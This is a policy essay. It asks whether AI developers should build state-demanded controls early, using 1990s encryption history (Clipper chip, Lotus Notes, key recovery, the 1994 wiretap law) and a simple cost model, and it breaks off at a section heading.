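# Should AI developers build in state-demanded controls before governments impose them?

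## What governments ask for, and the case for and against complying early

A state-demanded control is a technical feature or access arrangement that a government wants a company to build or accept. Makers of telephones, encryption software and internet services have faced such demands since the early 1990s, and AI developers face them now. Governments often request a control before requiring it by law. The company can then build the control while it still has a say in the design, or refuse and risk a law, order or ban that officials write without its input. Many people in industry and government believe that building the control early prevents such measures, and three decades of disputes provide evidence on whether it does.

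Governments ask AI developers for model access, user monitoring and jurisdictional restrictions. Model access covers who may use or test a model and when, including the government's own access before release. In 2026 the Trump administration began encouraging developers to submit new models for cybersecurity testing thirty days before public release, under a system that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes as voluntary.

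User monitoring means that a provider inspects what its users do and reports some of them to the authorities. When online services in the United States flag child sexual abuse images, they must already report them to a national clearinghouse (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, *Bugs in our Pockets*, 2021). The parallel demand on chatbot companies covers conversations, and it is vaguer because a provider can match images against a list of known illegal ones but has no such list for what people type.

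A jurisdictional restriction depends on the user's country, nationality or ownership, or on where the hardware is. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are, to catch smuggling to China. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and by November negotiators were discussing it as part of the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. If Foster is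 right, an industry's public claims about what engineers can build deserve some suspicion, which matters here because both sides of the argument rely on such claims.

### Accommodation, resistance and crudeness

Pre-emptive accommodation means building or accepting a state-demanded control before any law requires it, often to avoid a worse one. Principled resistance means refusing a control because one believes it is wrong or harmful in itself, and accepting the consequences. Refusing because the feature is expensive, or as an opening bid in a negotiation, is not principled resistance, though outsiders may not be able to tell the difference at the time.

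An imposed control is one that a government puts in place by law, order, sanction or blocking, without the company's consent. The usual fear is that it will be cruder than the control the government first asked for. "Cruder" needs a definition, or any control that a company dislikes will qualify. There are four tests, and each compares the imposed control with the original request:

- People affected: does it reach more people beyond its target?
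- Notice and review: does it come with less warning, or less chance to contest it?
- Security: does it weaken the product more for everyone who uses it?
- Reversibility: is it harder to undo?

The tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a government asks for two weeks of testing before a model's release, the developer refuses, and the government bars all foreign customers overnight. The ban is much cruder by the first two tests, but it doesn't affect the model's security, and an official can lift it with a signature. A location signal built into a chip may bother almost nobody but last as long as the chip does.

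### The case for building early

Supporters of complying early argue that some control is coming whatever the company does, and that engineers with time to think will design it better than officials in a crisis. James Comey made the second point during the dispute over encrypted phones and messages, when he was director of the FBI and was himself demanding access. He wanted companies to develop "intercept solutions during the design phase" because, he said, the alternative was "a patchwork solution when law enforcement comes knocking after the fact". *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) quotes this argument and then disputes it.

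Companies have made the argument too. An early example is *The case for targeted regulation*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic said that governments should act within eighteen months and that the window for preventing risks was closing. It argued that careful, narrow rules could capture most of the benefit of AI while limiting the danger, and that delay might bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would slow progress and still fail to prevent harm.

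Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing itself to stronger security and safeguards as its models cross defined capability thresholds. The company called such policies a prototype for regulation. It asked lawmakers to make developers publish them along with their risk evaluations, to give developers incentives to make the policies effective, and to keep the rules simple. It also conceded that outsiders had no way to check whether any company was following its policy.

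No government had demanded the scaling policy, and the essay argued for legislation, so this is not a pure case of accommodation. But the reasoning is the same: rules are coming, and whoever has a working design ready will influence them.

Anthropic has turned out to be right on the first point. Its eighteen months ended in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models that June and gave the company ninety minutes to take them down. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

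Anthropic's position has since shifted. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a California bill that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, it said the choice was between governing AI "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". It liked the bill partly because the bill relied on disclosure and avoided detailed technical mandates, and it noted that the requirements would formalise what Anthropic and several rivals already did.

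By June 2026 the company thought disclosure was no longer enough. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a law written then would probably have missed the important ones. Now that the risks were clearer, he wanted mandatory outside testing, modeled on aviation safety, and a government power to block dangerous models.

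Critics doubt the motives behind such offers from opposite directions. When the June proposal appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules in order to lock in its own dominance. In October, after Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, critics complained that it asked for too little. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than fifty deaths or serious injuries. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators could certify themselves and that the bill would override some state laws. The June proposal had considered licensing evaluators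 and had opposed overriding state law without a rigorous federal regime in its place.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the draft translated the framework into legislative language at policymakers' request and left out some of what the company wants. The company has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that a weak bill passed now could forestall a stronger one later. Accommodation that prevents a harsher control is good for the public only if that control was a bad idea.

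### The case for refusing

Digital-rights groups and security researchers object that a control is easier to demand, extend, copy abroad and abuse once it exists. The ratchet is the tendency of a control, once built, to spread to new uses because extending it takes little effort.

Their best worked example is Apple's August 2021 plan to scan photographs on its customers' phones. The software would have compared pictures bound for Apple's cloud storage with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple designed the scan carefully, limiting it to material that nobody disputes is illegal and letting customers avoid it by turning off the backup. EFF (2021) read the plan as early accommodation, saying that Apple had "caved to the pressure" after governments had asked for years for a way around its encryption.

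The researchers objected that nothing technical held those limits in place. Abelson and colleagues wrote, "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." EFF called Apple's scanner "a fully built system just waiting for external pressure". A policy decision could add other kinds of image to the list, and a software update could extend the search to text. Before the plan, Apple could tell a government that it had no means of scanning phones. Once the system was in place, it would have had to say that it could scan them but would not, which is a much weaker answer to a court order.

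Researchers and officials disagree most clearly about whether other countries would copy the demand. The 2015 paper asked whether a British developer whose messaging app has users in China would have to give Chinese police access once it had given access to the British. EFF expected other countries to make the same request of Apple, whatever their intentions. American officials reply, in an account published by the Hoover Institution, that doing nothing also causes problems internationally, because so many of the world's communications providers fall under US jurisdiction. This is somewhat persuasive where police need evidence, but it doesn't address the worry about what a less scrupulous government would do with the same tool.

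To illustrate the risk of abuse, Abelson and colleagues pointed in 2015 to Google's database of surveillance targets, which Chinese agents had broken into, presumably to learn which of their own people the Americans were watching. In *From Clipper Chips to Claude*, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, extend the reasoning to AI. They write that anyone who finds a backdoor built for the police can use it, and they think the same holds when a developer alters a model's safety features for one powerful customer. The analogy is loose, because a weakness in shared encryption code exposes every user of the code, while a special version of a model for one ministry need not change the version that everyone else has.

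Apple's case also bears on the claim that good engineers make good controls. Abelson and colleagues concluded that Apple had assigned some of the best people in the field and still had no secure and trustworthy design. Apple postponed the plan after protests that included petitions with 60,000 signatures, and had dropped it by December 2022, so the case can't show whether governments would have pushed for broader scanning once the system was in place.

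### The conditional view

A middle position is that the answer depends on the control and on the legal limits on the government asking for it. Several of the sources already quoted hold some form of this view. The 2015 paper did not object to lawful surveillance orders as such. EFF calls export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse" but grants that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited rules, if they are rational and evenhanded.

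The 2021 paper borrowed principles that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had drawn up for police access to phones. Access should require due legal process, the means of opening one phone should not work on others, security should not fall for the general public, and each use should be auditable. Scanning software on every phone fails these conditions. Speed cameras that detect only speeding cars, and the software that stops photocopiers from reproducing banknotes, show that a narrow control can stay narrow. The principles match the first three tests of crudeness fairly well, but none of them covers reversibility.

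Among the AI demands, a government laboratory's test of an unreleased model looks closer to the photocopier. The test gives officials no information about the people who will use the model, and testing ends if the developer stops supplying models. It is still risky because testers may receive versions with the safeguards removed, which would be worth stealing. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) asked anyone with such access to protect it accordingly. A system that reads every conversation looks closer to Apple's scanner, because changing what it searches for changes its purpose.

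The same framework would let the government block a model, subject to what Anthropic calls safeguards against overreach. The agency could act only on listed violations, would have to treat all developers alike, and might have to go to court for every remedy, with fast review for the company. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism.

Legal limits are an unreliable basis for the decision, though, because a company that sells in many countries answers to many governments, and each will change. A control acceptable under today's courts may still be in place after those courts have changed, which is a reason to give heavy weight to how easily it can be reversed.

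### When building early pays

The disagreement becomes easier to handle with a few symbols. Let A be the cost of building the control now and C the cost of the control the government would impose. Let p be the chance of imposition after a refusal, and q the chance of imposition after accommodation. Refusing costs p × C on average. Accommodating costs A for certain, plus q × C, because the government may go on to impose its own control anyway. Building early therefore pays only if

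A < (p − q) × C.

Take C = 100, A = 20, p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. Accommodation lowers the chance of a loss of 100 by ten points, which is worth 10, and the company pays 20 for it. It should refuse, even though the imposed control would cost five times as much as the voluntary one and has an even chance of arriving. Other values, with A and C unchanged, give these results:

| p (after refusal) | q (after accommodation) | (p − q) × C | Does building early pay? |
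|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 10 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 30 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 25 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −10 | No, at any price |

In the second row the imposed control is nearly certain, yet building early is a worse choice than in the first, because a high p favors building early only if q is much lower. Most advocacy for accommodation argues that p is high: the law is coming, the public is frightened, and the next incident will force officials to act. But a government under those pressures may impose its control on cooperative companies too. The last row shows a ratchet, in which building the control convinces officials that it works and makes them want more. In that case q rises above p, so building early makes an imposed control more likely.

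The rule leaves out the possibility that a company's early design could make a law milder without preventing it. If D is the cost of the control imposed after accommodation, the condition becomes A < p × C − q × D. With p = 0.5, C = 100, q = 0.9 and D = 20, the right-hand side is 32, so building early is worthwhile if A is below 32, even though a law is 90% likely to follow. SB 53 appears to fit this pattern, since it put into law what companies were already doing. But it is only a disclosure law, and nobody knows what California would have passed if the companies had done nothing.

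The result also depends on whose losses are counted. In the first example, the company might pay 5 of the 20 for engineering while its users lose 15 in privacy. Of the 100 lost if a control is imposed, the company might lose 80 in sales and its users might bear the other 20. The company then compares 5 with a tenth of 80, which is 8, and builds the control. For everybody together, the comparison is still 20 against 10, which favors waiting. A company can also leave others worse off by refusing, as when it turns down an inexpensive control and a government then blocks a service that millions of people rely on. Someone who refuses on principle will not decide by this sum, but can still use it to see how much is lost by refusing and who loses it.

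Nobody can look up p and q, so they have to be estimated from past cases. Economists have studied the same bet in industries that regulate themselves to keep legislators away, but for technology companies the evidence is mostly a modest number of disputes, each with its own politics. These disputes can be compared by asking what the government demanded and under what power, what the company did, what followed and whether it was cruder than the original request, and whether the control later grew. Outcomes after refusals help estimate p, and outcomes after accommodations help estimate q, which is harder to estimate because a company that complies quietly leaves little trace. Later growth affects the true size of A, since a company that builds a control for one purpose may end up having to support several.

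## United States limits on encryption, 1993 to 2000

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, a very large number, and anyone with the right key can unscramble it. An eavesdropper without the key can still try every possible key. Engineers measure keys in bits (binary digits), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many as a 56-bit key. If the rest of the design is sound, the key's length determines who has enough computing power to break the encryption.

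### Weak encryption for export

American law let people inside the country use encryption of any strength, but exporting it required an arms licence from the State Department because encryption fell under the same munitions laws as rocket launchers. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in his memoir of the period, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), that the rule applied even to free software offered for download. In practice, a company could export ordinary software without a long argument only if its keys had no more than 40 bits. That limit came from a 1992 deal between the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Products within the limit passed review in seven or fifteen days.

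The export limit also weakened security at home. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history based partly on interviews with people who fought over the policy, note that manufacturers often made only the weaker version of a product rather than make two. Netscape did publish two versions of its web browser, but the strong one was so hard to get that most people, Americans included, ended up with the export version. A 40-bit key gave little protection. In December 1995 a Massachusetts company cracked one in less than eight days on a single $83,000 computer, according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

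A crude control was already in force when the government made its request, and complying with the request was a way out of that control. Advocates of early compliance usually warn about a different order of events.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a voluntary programme built around the Clipper chip, which government engineers had designed for devices that attached to ordinary telephones.

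Each chip carried its own permanent secret key, the unit key. For every call, the two phones agreed on a new key, the session key, and used it to scramble the conversation. The chip also sent a copy of the session key with the call, locked with the unit key. To listen, police first needed legal authority for a wiretap. They would then record the call, extract the chip's serial number, and take the number and their paperwork to two agencies that each held one part of the unit key. Police needed both parts to rebuild the unit key, unlock the session key and hear the call. The administration later chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury to hold the parts. This kind of arrangement is called key escrow.

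Against everybody else the chip was strong, with an 80-bit key. The administration also hinted that it might allow wider exports.

The Clinton administration also raised the possibility of legal limits on stronger encryption if the Clipper chip did not solve the problem. The questions and answers issued with the announcement called this "a fundamental policy question" for a later review, and declined to recognise a right to unbreakable encryption. A classified FBI report from 1992, which Jarvis and Martin quote, had already argued for prohibiting cryptography that police could not decrypt in real time. A company weighing the offer in 1993 had good reason to fear that refusing would bring stricter controls.

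AT&T agreed to use the Clipper chip before the public had heard of it. In 1992 the company had announced the TSD-3600D, a box that connected between a telephone's base and handset and encrypted calls with DES, a standard cipher with a 56-bit key. Officials worried that criminals would buy it. By Blaze's account, the NSA hurriedly drew up the escrow system and the government persuaded AT&T to replace DES with it, promising to buy a significant quantity of the new devices at more than $1,000 each. AT&T announced the Clipper model when the White House announced the chip, and recalled the DES model.

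No other company ever made a full Clipper product, and the Justice Department was the only significant buyer of AT&T's. In February 1994 the government adopted NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), which was voluntary but allowed federal agencies to specify escrow when they bought equipment. That did not create a market either. Neither criminals nor foreign buyers had any reason to choose a phone whose calls American authorities could decrypt. Clipper was also expensive because it needed a dedicated chip, whereas software could by then encrypt at almost no cost. In 1994 Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the chip's encryption while shutting out the police, although Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel quoted in *A history of backdoors* (2015), has stressed that the finding did not call into question the chip's protection of its users. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed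 even with a sounder chip. Clipper was defunct by 1996, and NIST withdrew the standard as obsolete in 2015.

AT&T gave up a phone it had designed for private customers and got one large order in exchange. It probably avoided nothing by doing so, since the government never banned phones like the one it recalled.

### Lotus Notes

Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, got something more useful for its cooperation. Its Notes program handled email and shared documents for large organisations, and by 1996 its foreign customers knew how weak 40-bit encryption was. *Crippled Notes export encryption* (1996) reports that Ray Ozzie, the program's lead developer, told a security conference that these customers had "basically lost confidence in 40-bit cryptography".

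Lotus negotiated an exception. The export edition of Notes 4.0 protected data with 64-bit keys, but attached 24 of those bits to the data in a form the US government could read. *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996), written on behalf of the Lotus unit that developed Notes, describes the design. Notes encrypted the 24 bits with a public key supplied by the government, so that only the holder of the matching private key could read them. The receiving copy of Notes refused to decrypt the data unless the encrypted bits were present and correct. According to EE Times' *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (1996), the public key came from the NSA.

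To see what the 24 bits were worth, take a computer that tries a million keys a second:

- A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Trying them all takes 1.1 million seconds, or about 13 days.
- A 64-bit key has 2^64 possible values, about 18.4 quintillion. Trying them all takes about 585,000 years.

The US government, with 24 bits in hand, faced the 13 days. Anyone else faced the 585,000 years.

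In theory, the deal left no customer worse off. Before it, anyone with such a computer could decrypt a foreign user's message in 13 days. Afterwards only the US government could, and no faster than before. A thief who stole the government's private key would still have needed 13 days, as anyone had before the deal. Lotus openly disliked the arrangement. Ozzie called it "a short-term, pragmatic solution" that the company was desperate enough to negotiate, and Kaufman's paper restated its opposition to the export rules.

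Foreign customers were angry when they found out. *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A* (Laurin and Froste, 1997), an article in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, reported that Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 users in Sweden, including all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax officials and staff at the defence department. Neither the defence department's head of data security nor the parliament's director had known about the 24 bits. The director said that Sweden should not leave such keys to the US government or anyone else. A Swedish business federation had surveyed about 60 companies and found them firmly against depositing keys in the United States. The security chief of SKF, a large manufacturer, complained that the Americans behaved as if there were no crooks in their own agencies. Lotus confirmed how the system worked but could not tell the reporters which agencies held the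 key or what rules governed its use.

Lotus had not hidden the deal. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, and Kaufman had posted his paper to a public mailing list, almost two years earlier, but the news had not reached the program's users. None of the Swedes in the article announced that they were dropping Notes, so the damage to sales is unclear. They objected to access by the U.S. government, even though the 40-bit limit had always allowed it. Customers may more easily forgive a weakness that the law forces on every American exporter than one that their own supplier has negotiated.

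### The 1996 bargain

In July 1996 the administration stopped insisting that federal agencies hold the keys, said that trusted private companies could hold them instead, and renamed the policy "key recovery". Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed it as a service for people who lose their keys. In October Vice President Gore announced that, for two years, any company could export 56-bit products if it committed to building key recovery into later ones.

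People usually associate this bargain with Executive Order 13026, which Clinton signed on 15 November, but its text, The White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), contains no 56-bit limit and mentions key recovery only as something that export controls may promote. The order set conditions for moving commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, and a memorandum of the same day, The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), directed the move.

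The detailed terms are in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule that took effect on 30 December. An exporter of 56-bit products had to submit a business and marketing plan showing how, over two years, it would develop or sell products that let officials with legal authority read a user's data "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". It had to renew its permission every six months, and could do so only if it met the plan's milestones. The permission ended on 31 December 1998, after which, under Gore's proposal, anything stronger than 40 bits would need key recovery.

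The rule allowed fairly little notice or review. It took effect the day it was published, and the bureau invited comments afterwards. Clinton had also determined in the order that courts and the public could not examine whether equivalent foreign products were already on sale, because doing so would reveal classified information. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group with industry funding, complained in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that the policy would build a global surveillance mechanism "without privacy safeguards".

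Many firms still signed up. Eleven of them, including Apple, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and the encryption company RSA, formed a Key Recovery Alliance in October 1996, and membership grew to more than fifty. Joining the alliance was not the same as filing a plan with the Commerce Department, so the membership is only a rough guide to which firms took the bargain, and a rougher one to which supported it. RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". Years later he told Jarvis and Martin that some members simply hadn't wanted to say no, while others had wanted to help.

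The calculation in the previous section assumes that a company that accommodates a control bears its full burden. A company that complies half-heartedly, by promising key recovery, selling 56-bit products for two years and waiting for the policy to collapse, bears much less. This strategy depends on guessing correctly that the policy will collapse.

The reward was also losing value because 56-bit keys were becoming easier to break. Trying every possible key at a million guesses a second would take about 2,300 years, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation used a purpose-built machine to find one in less than three days.

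### What ended the limits

The government dropped the bargain on the day it was due to expire. A rule in the Federal Register (1998), effective on 31 December, allowed 56-bit exports to all but seven countries after a technical review and abolished the marketing plans and six-monthly checks. It also allowed exports with keys of any length to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to insurers, health organisations and online merchants in approved countries. In January 2000 the Commerce Department extended this to retail products generally, again after a review, and made an exception for publicly available source code. In 2002 it let companies export mass-market products with keys above 64 bits to most countries without a licence, after a 30-day review (Federal Register, 2002). In 2008 the Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) deleted the licence category for key recovery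 because it was obsolete.

One possible cause was a lawsuit. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had spent several years asking for permission to export a short encryption program he had written. He sued the State Department in 1995 with EFF's backing. In 1996 Judge Patel, in California, ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. She objected that officials had no deadline for deciding and applicants had no right to judicial review. After Clinton moved the rules to the Commerce Department, she struck those down as well, but the government obtained a stay while it appealed.

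A judge in Washington, by contrast, dismissed Phil Karn's case as a political question. Karn had asked to export a disk of code from a book that had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas. In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one, then withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The new rules came out before the rehearing.

Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven participants in 2021 about why key escrow failed, and most put industry's objections first. McConnell said that the lawsuits never came up in the policy papers sent to the president. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had advised the FBI and supported Clipper, did not think the rulings were a big factor. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, was the main dissenter. He called the court rulings the "main driver" and thought industry had little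 influence. The interviews are thin evidence, because only eleven people were recalling events from about 25 years earlier, and some of them had been paid to lobby. But McConnell, Denning and William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, had all been on the government's side or close to it, so they had no obvious reason to overstate industry's influence.

Their evidence concerns the end of key escrow, which Jarvis and Martin date to late 1997. The export limits lasted two more years, and Bernstein won on appeal during that time. The 2000 rules made an exception for published source code, the kind of material Bernstein had sued over, and his lawsuit probably deserves much of the credit for it. There is less reason to think the lawsuit freed commercial products from the limits.

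Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, attributes Clipper's failure to free encryption programs. The best known of these was PGP, which Philip Zimmermann released in 1991. The interviewees mostly disagreed, because PGP was too hard for ordinary people to use. Baker said the NSA worried about large companies and expected small ones to make mistakes it could exploit.

Foreign competition and lobbying are hard to separate, because foreign competition was the lobbyists' main argument. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association counted 143 encryption products made abroad and 133 made in the United States. In 1998 a presidential advisory panel found that American software firms were pairing their products with foreign encryption, and that suppliers in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had benefited from the US rules. Reinsch told Jarvis and Martin that if foreigners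 were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better that they buy American. Escrow lost any chance of becoming universal in 1997, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it and the European Commission rejected it.

Microsoft led the lobbying, much of it through trade associations. Baker thinks officials never tested Microsoft's claim that foreigners would refuse escrowed products. Sellers could have kept Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, under Turkish courts, but "nobody looked too closely". Jim Dempsey, who worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology, concedes that the claim became "an almost immovable object" whether or not it was true. The Swedish reaction to Notes suggests it was at least partly true. Industry's warnings about lost sales, made believable by real foreign products, probably did the most to end the limits, and the Bernstein case added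 pressure late on. The 2000 rules put into law a loosening that had begun in 1998.

Congress is less important than it looks. Members introduced bills to restrict encryption and bills to free it, and neither kind passed.

### What the weak modes left behind

The export versions outlived the rules. Web servers had needed to communicate with export browsers, so programmers built weak modes into the software at both ends, and many of them were still there long after anyone needed them. In 2015 and 2016 researchers showed that attackers could exploit these leftovers against connections that should have been strong:

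| Vulnerability | Disclosed | Share exposed, as its discoverers estimated |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | More than a third of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted |
| Logjam | May 2015 | About 8% of the million most popular websites |
| DROWN | March 2016 | About a third of all web servers offering encrypted connections |

The shares are of different groups of servers, so they cannot be ranked against each other. Many of the people at risk had never used an export product, and some had been children when the limits ended. This bears on reversibility, the fourth test of crudeness. The Commerce Department could end the limits by publishing a rule, but thousands of server operators had to remove the code, and most of them did not know it was there. Key recovery would have put far more code into far more products, and would probably have been at least as hard to remove.

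### Resisters and compliers

On the whole, firms that resisted did not face cruder controls than firms that complied, except in 1997 and 1998. In those years, a company that would not promise key recovery generally had to keep its mass-market exports at 40-bit encryption, while one that promised could export 56-bit encryption. The 40-bit limit predated the government's request for key recovery, so companies that refused stayed under the same limit as before, and at the end of 1998 they got the same freedom as those that had promised.

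Microsoft resisted for commercial reasons, so its case is weak evidence about companies that refuse on principle. Zimmermann is a better example. He had hurried to finish PGP because of a Senate bill stating that the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages, so the threat of a control sped up the development of the tool that officials feared. US Customs opened a criminal investigation into the program's export in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason. The investigation was a serious burden on him, but it did not lead to a new control on anybody else.

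The ban the FBI wanted never came. The companies that promised key recovery may have helped prevent it by giving the administration something to show for its policy. Gore's office boasted in 1996 of "a critical mass of companies willing to work with us", and a government with no partners might have asked Congress for a mandate. Nobody can test this, and judging by the bills that did reach Congress, a mandate would probably have struggled to pass.

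More troublingly, the government may have replaced an open request with a secret control. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 describe a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have invested more in covert access after losing the public argument. One suspected result was a weakened random number generator in a public standard. RSA, whose chief executive had campaigned against escrow, made the generator the default in one of its toolkits, reportedly after a $10 million payment from the NSA. The company denied knowingly adding a backdoor.

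A hidden weakness is much cruder than Clipper because it puts every customer at risk, nobody is told about it, and no court needs to approve its use. It is doubtful that refusing escrow led to such weaknesses, but if it did, the case for refusing is weaker than it looks. A British intelligence document from 2010 dates the NSA's effort to roughly the previous decade, which is consistent with a link. But Clipper's keys were meant for wiretaps with legal authority, and the NSA would still have wanted to read foreign traffic that no American chip protected.

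It is also unclear how much the police lost. Blaze found that investigators ran into encryption in six of 3,194 reported wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Baker replied in 2021 that criminals and terrorists were by then seriously using strong encryption and that the consequences were only starting to appear.

The case suggests that p, the chance that refusing leads to an imposed control, is low for an industry with large foreign sales and credible foreign rivals. Telephone companies, by contrast, could not plausibly claim that a mandate would drive their American customers to foreign firms, and in 1994 Congress required them to build in wiretap access.

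## The 1994 United States wiretap law and its extension

A 1968 law let police tap phones with a court order but did not specify how phone companies had to help. When the FBI asked a local company for lines and connections soon afterwards, the company refused, and in 1970 a federal appeals court found that the law did not oblige it to cooperate. Two months later, with little debate, Congress required phone companies to give police whatever technical assistance a tap needed, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994). The company's refusal led almost at once to an imposed control, though a fairly mild one, since police still needed a court order and had to pay the company's reasonable expenses.

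The new duty did not specify whether a company had to design its network to allow tapping. This hardly mattered for two decades, because police could connect to the pair of copper wires that made up a phone line. By the early 1990s, digital switches, mobile phones and features such as call forwarding were making taps harder, and the break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly had left police with many more companies to deal with.

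### The FBI's drafts and the 1994 negotiation

In 1992 the FBI proposed a law that would have made companies build wiretap access into every communications medium, including online services. EFF led the opposition and got much of the credit for stopping it. As part of its argument, EFF suggested in a 1992 newsletter that industry and civil-liberties groups might have had a harder time defeating S. 266 in 1991 if the wiretap law had already been in force. S. 266 was the Senate bill that hurried Zimmermann into finishing his encryption program, PGP.

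The FBI tried again under President Clinton. Its proposals had won little support until Louis Freeh, who became the bureau's director in 1993, began lobbying for the bill in person, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005). In March 1994 Freeh told Congress that an informal survey had found 91 cases in which technology had hindered an authorised tap or call trace. Some people still doubted that there was a problem, so the FBI surveyed police agencies again and reported 183 cases. The largest group, 54 cases, involved mobile networks with too few ports for all the taps police wanted, which more equipment could have fixed. The FBI gave Congress the details in confidence, so outsiders could not check them. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, agreed that the obstacles were real. At a House hearing that September, trade groups for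 telephone companies and equipment makers joined EFF in questioning whether any law was necessary, according to a summary by EFF (1994).

Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, who had helped stop the earlier bills, concluded in 1994 that some version was bound to pass that year. They wrote a narrower bill to block the FBI's and asked EFF to help. EFF agreed but still maintained that the law was unnecessary. Its director, Drew Taubman, later said that many of the group's friends in Congress were retiring or losing their seats, which made 1994 the best chance to win privacy protections. In the notation of the first section, EFF had decided that p, the chance of a law after a refusal, was close to 1, and it tried to reduce D, the harm from the law that would follow cooperation.

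The negotiators changed the FBI's plan in several ways, as the bill's text and the August 1994 analysis by EFF (1994) show:

| Question | FBI's earlier drafts | Leahy and Edwards's law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must build in access? | Providers of every communications medium | Telephone and mobile companies and other common carriers, but not "information services" such as email |
| Must a carrier decrypt messages? | Yes | Only if it supplied the encryption and holds what is needed to undo it |
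| Who writes the technical standards? | The Attorney General | Industry bodies, with appeals to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) |
| Who switches on a tap? | Police, remotely | An employee of the carrier |

EFF also won protections that had little to do with network design. Police had been able to use a subpoena, which no judge had to approve, to get records of whom a person emailed. The law made them go to court and offer "specific and articulable facts" connecting the records to an investigation. It also barred them from locating a mobile phone under the weak legal authority for logging dialled numbers.

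The bill authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers, which EFF valued as a cap on surveillance spending. The FBI thought this would cover all reasonable costs, but the industry estimated them at $2.5 billion to $5 billion. EFF argued that a carrier should have to comply only as far as the government had paid. The final law adopted that principle for equipment in service by the start of 1995, but generally left carriers to pay for compliance in newer equipment.

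Phone companies opposed the bill for a different reason, saying they were already accommodating the FBI without a law. In an October 1994 memo that EFF passed on to its readers, Edwards wrote that a committee of the major phone companies, cellular providers and equipment makers had been working with the FBI for over a year on designs for wiretap access. Its members signed non-disclosure agreements, and its remit did not include privacy. Edwards expected future networks to be easy to tap with or without his bill, so he concentrated on whether the public could see and challenge the decisions. He was defending his own bill, but the companies' argument against it supports his account. The mandate was better than the earlier voluntary arrangement on notice and review, one of the four tests of crudeness.

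### What a carrier must be able to do

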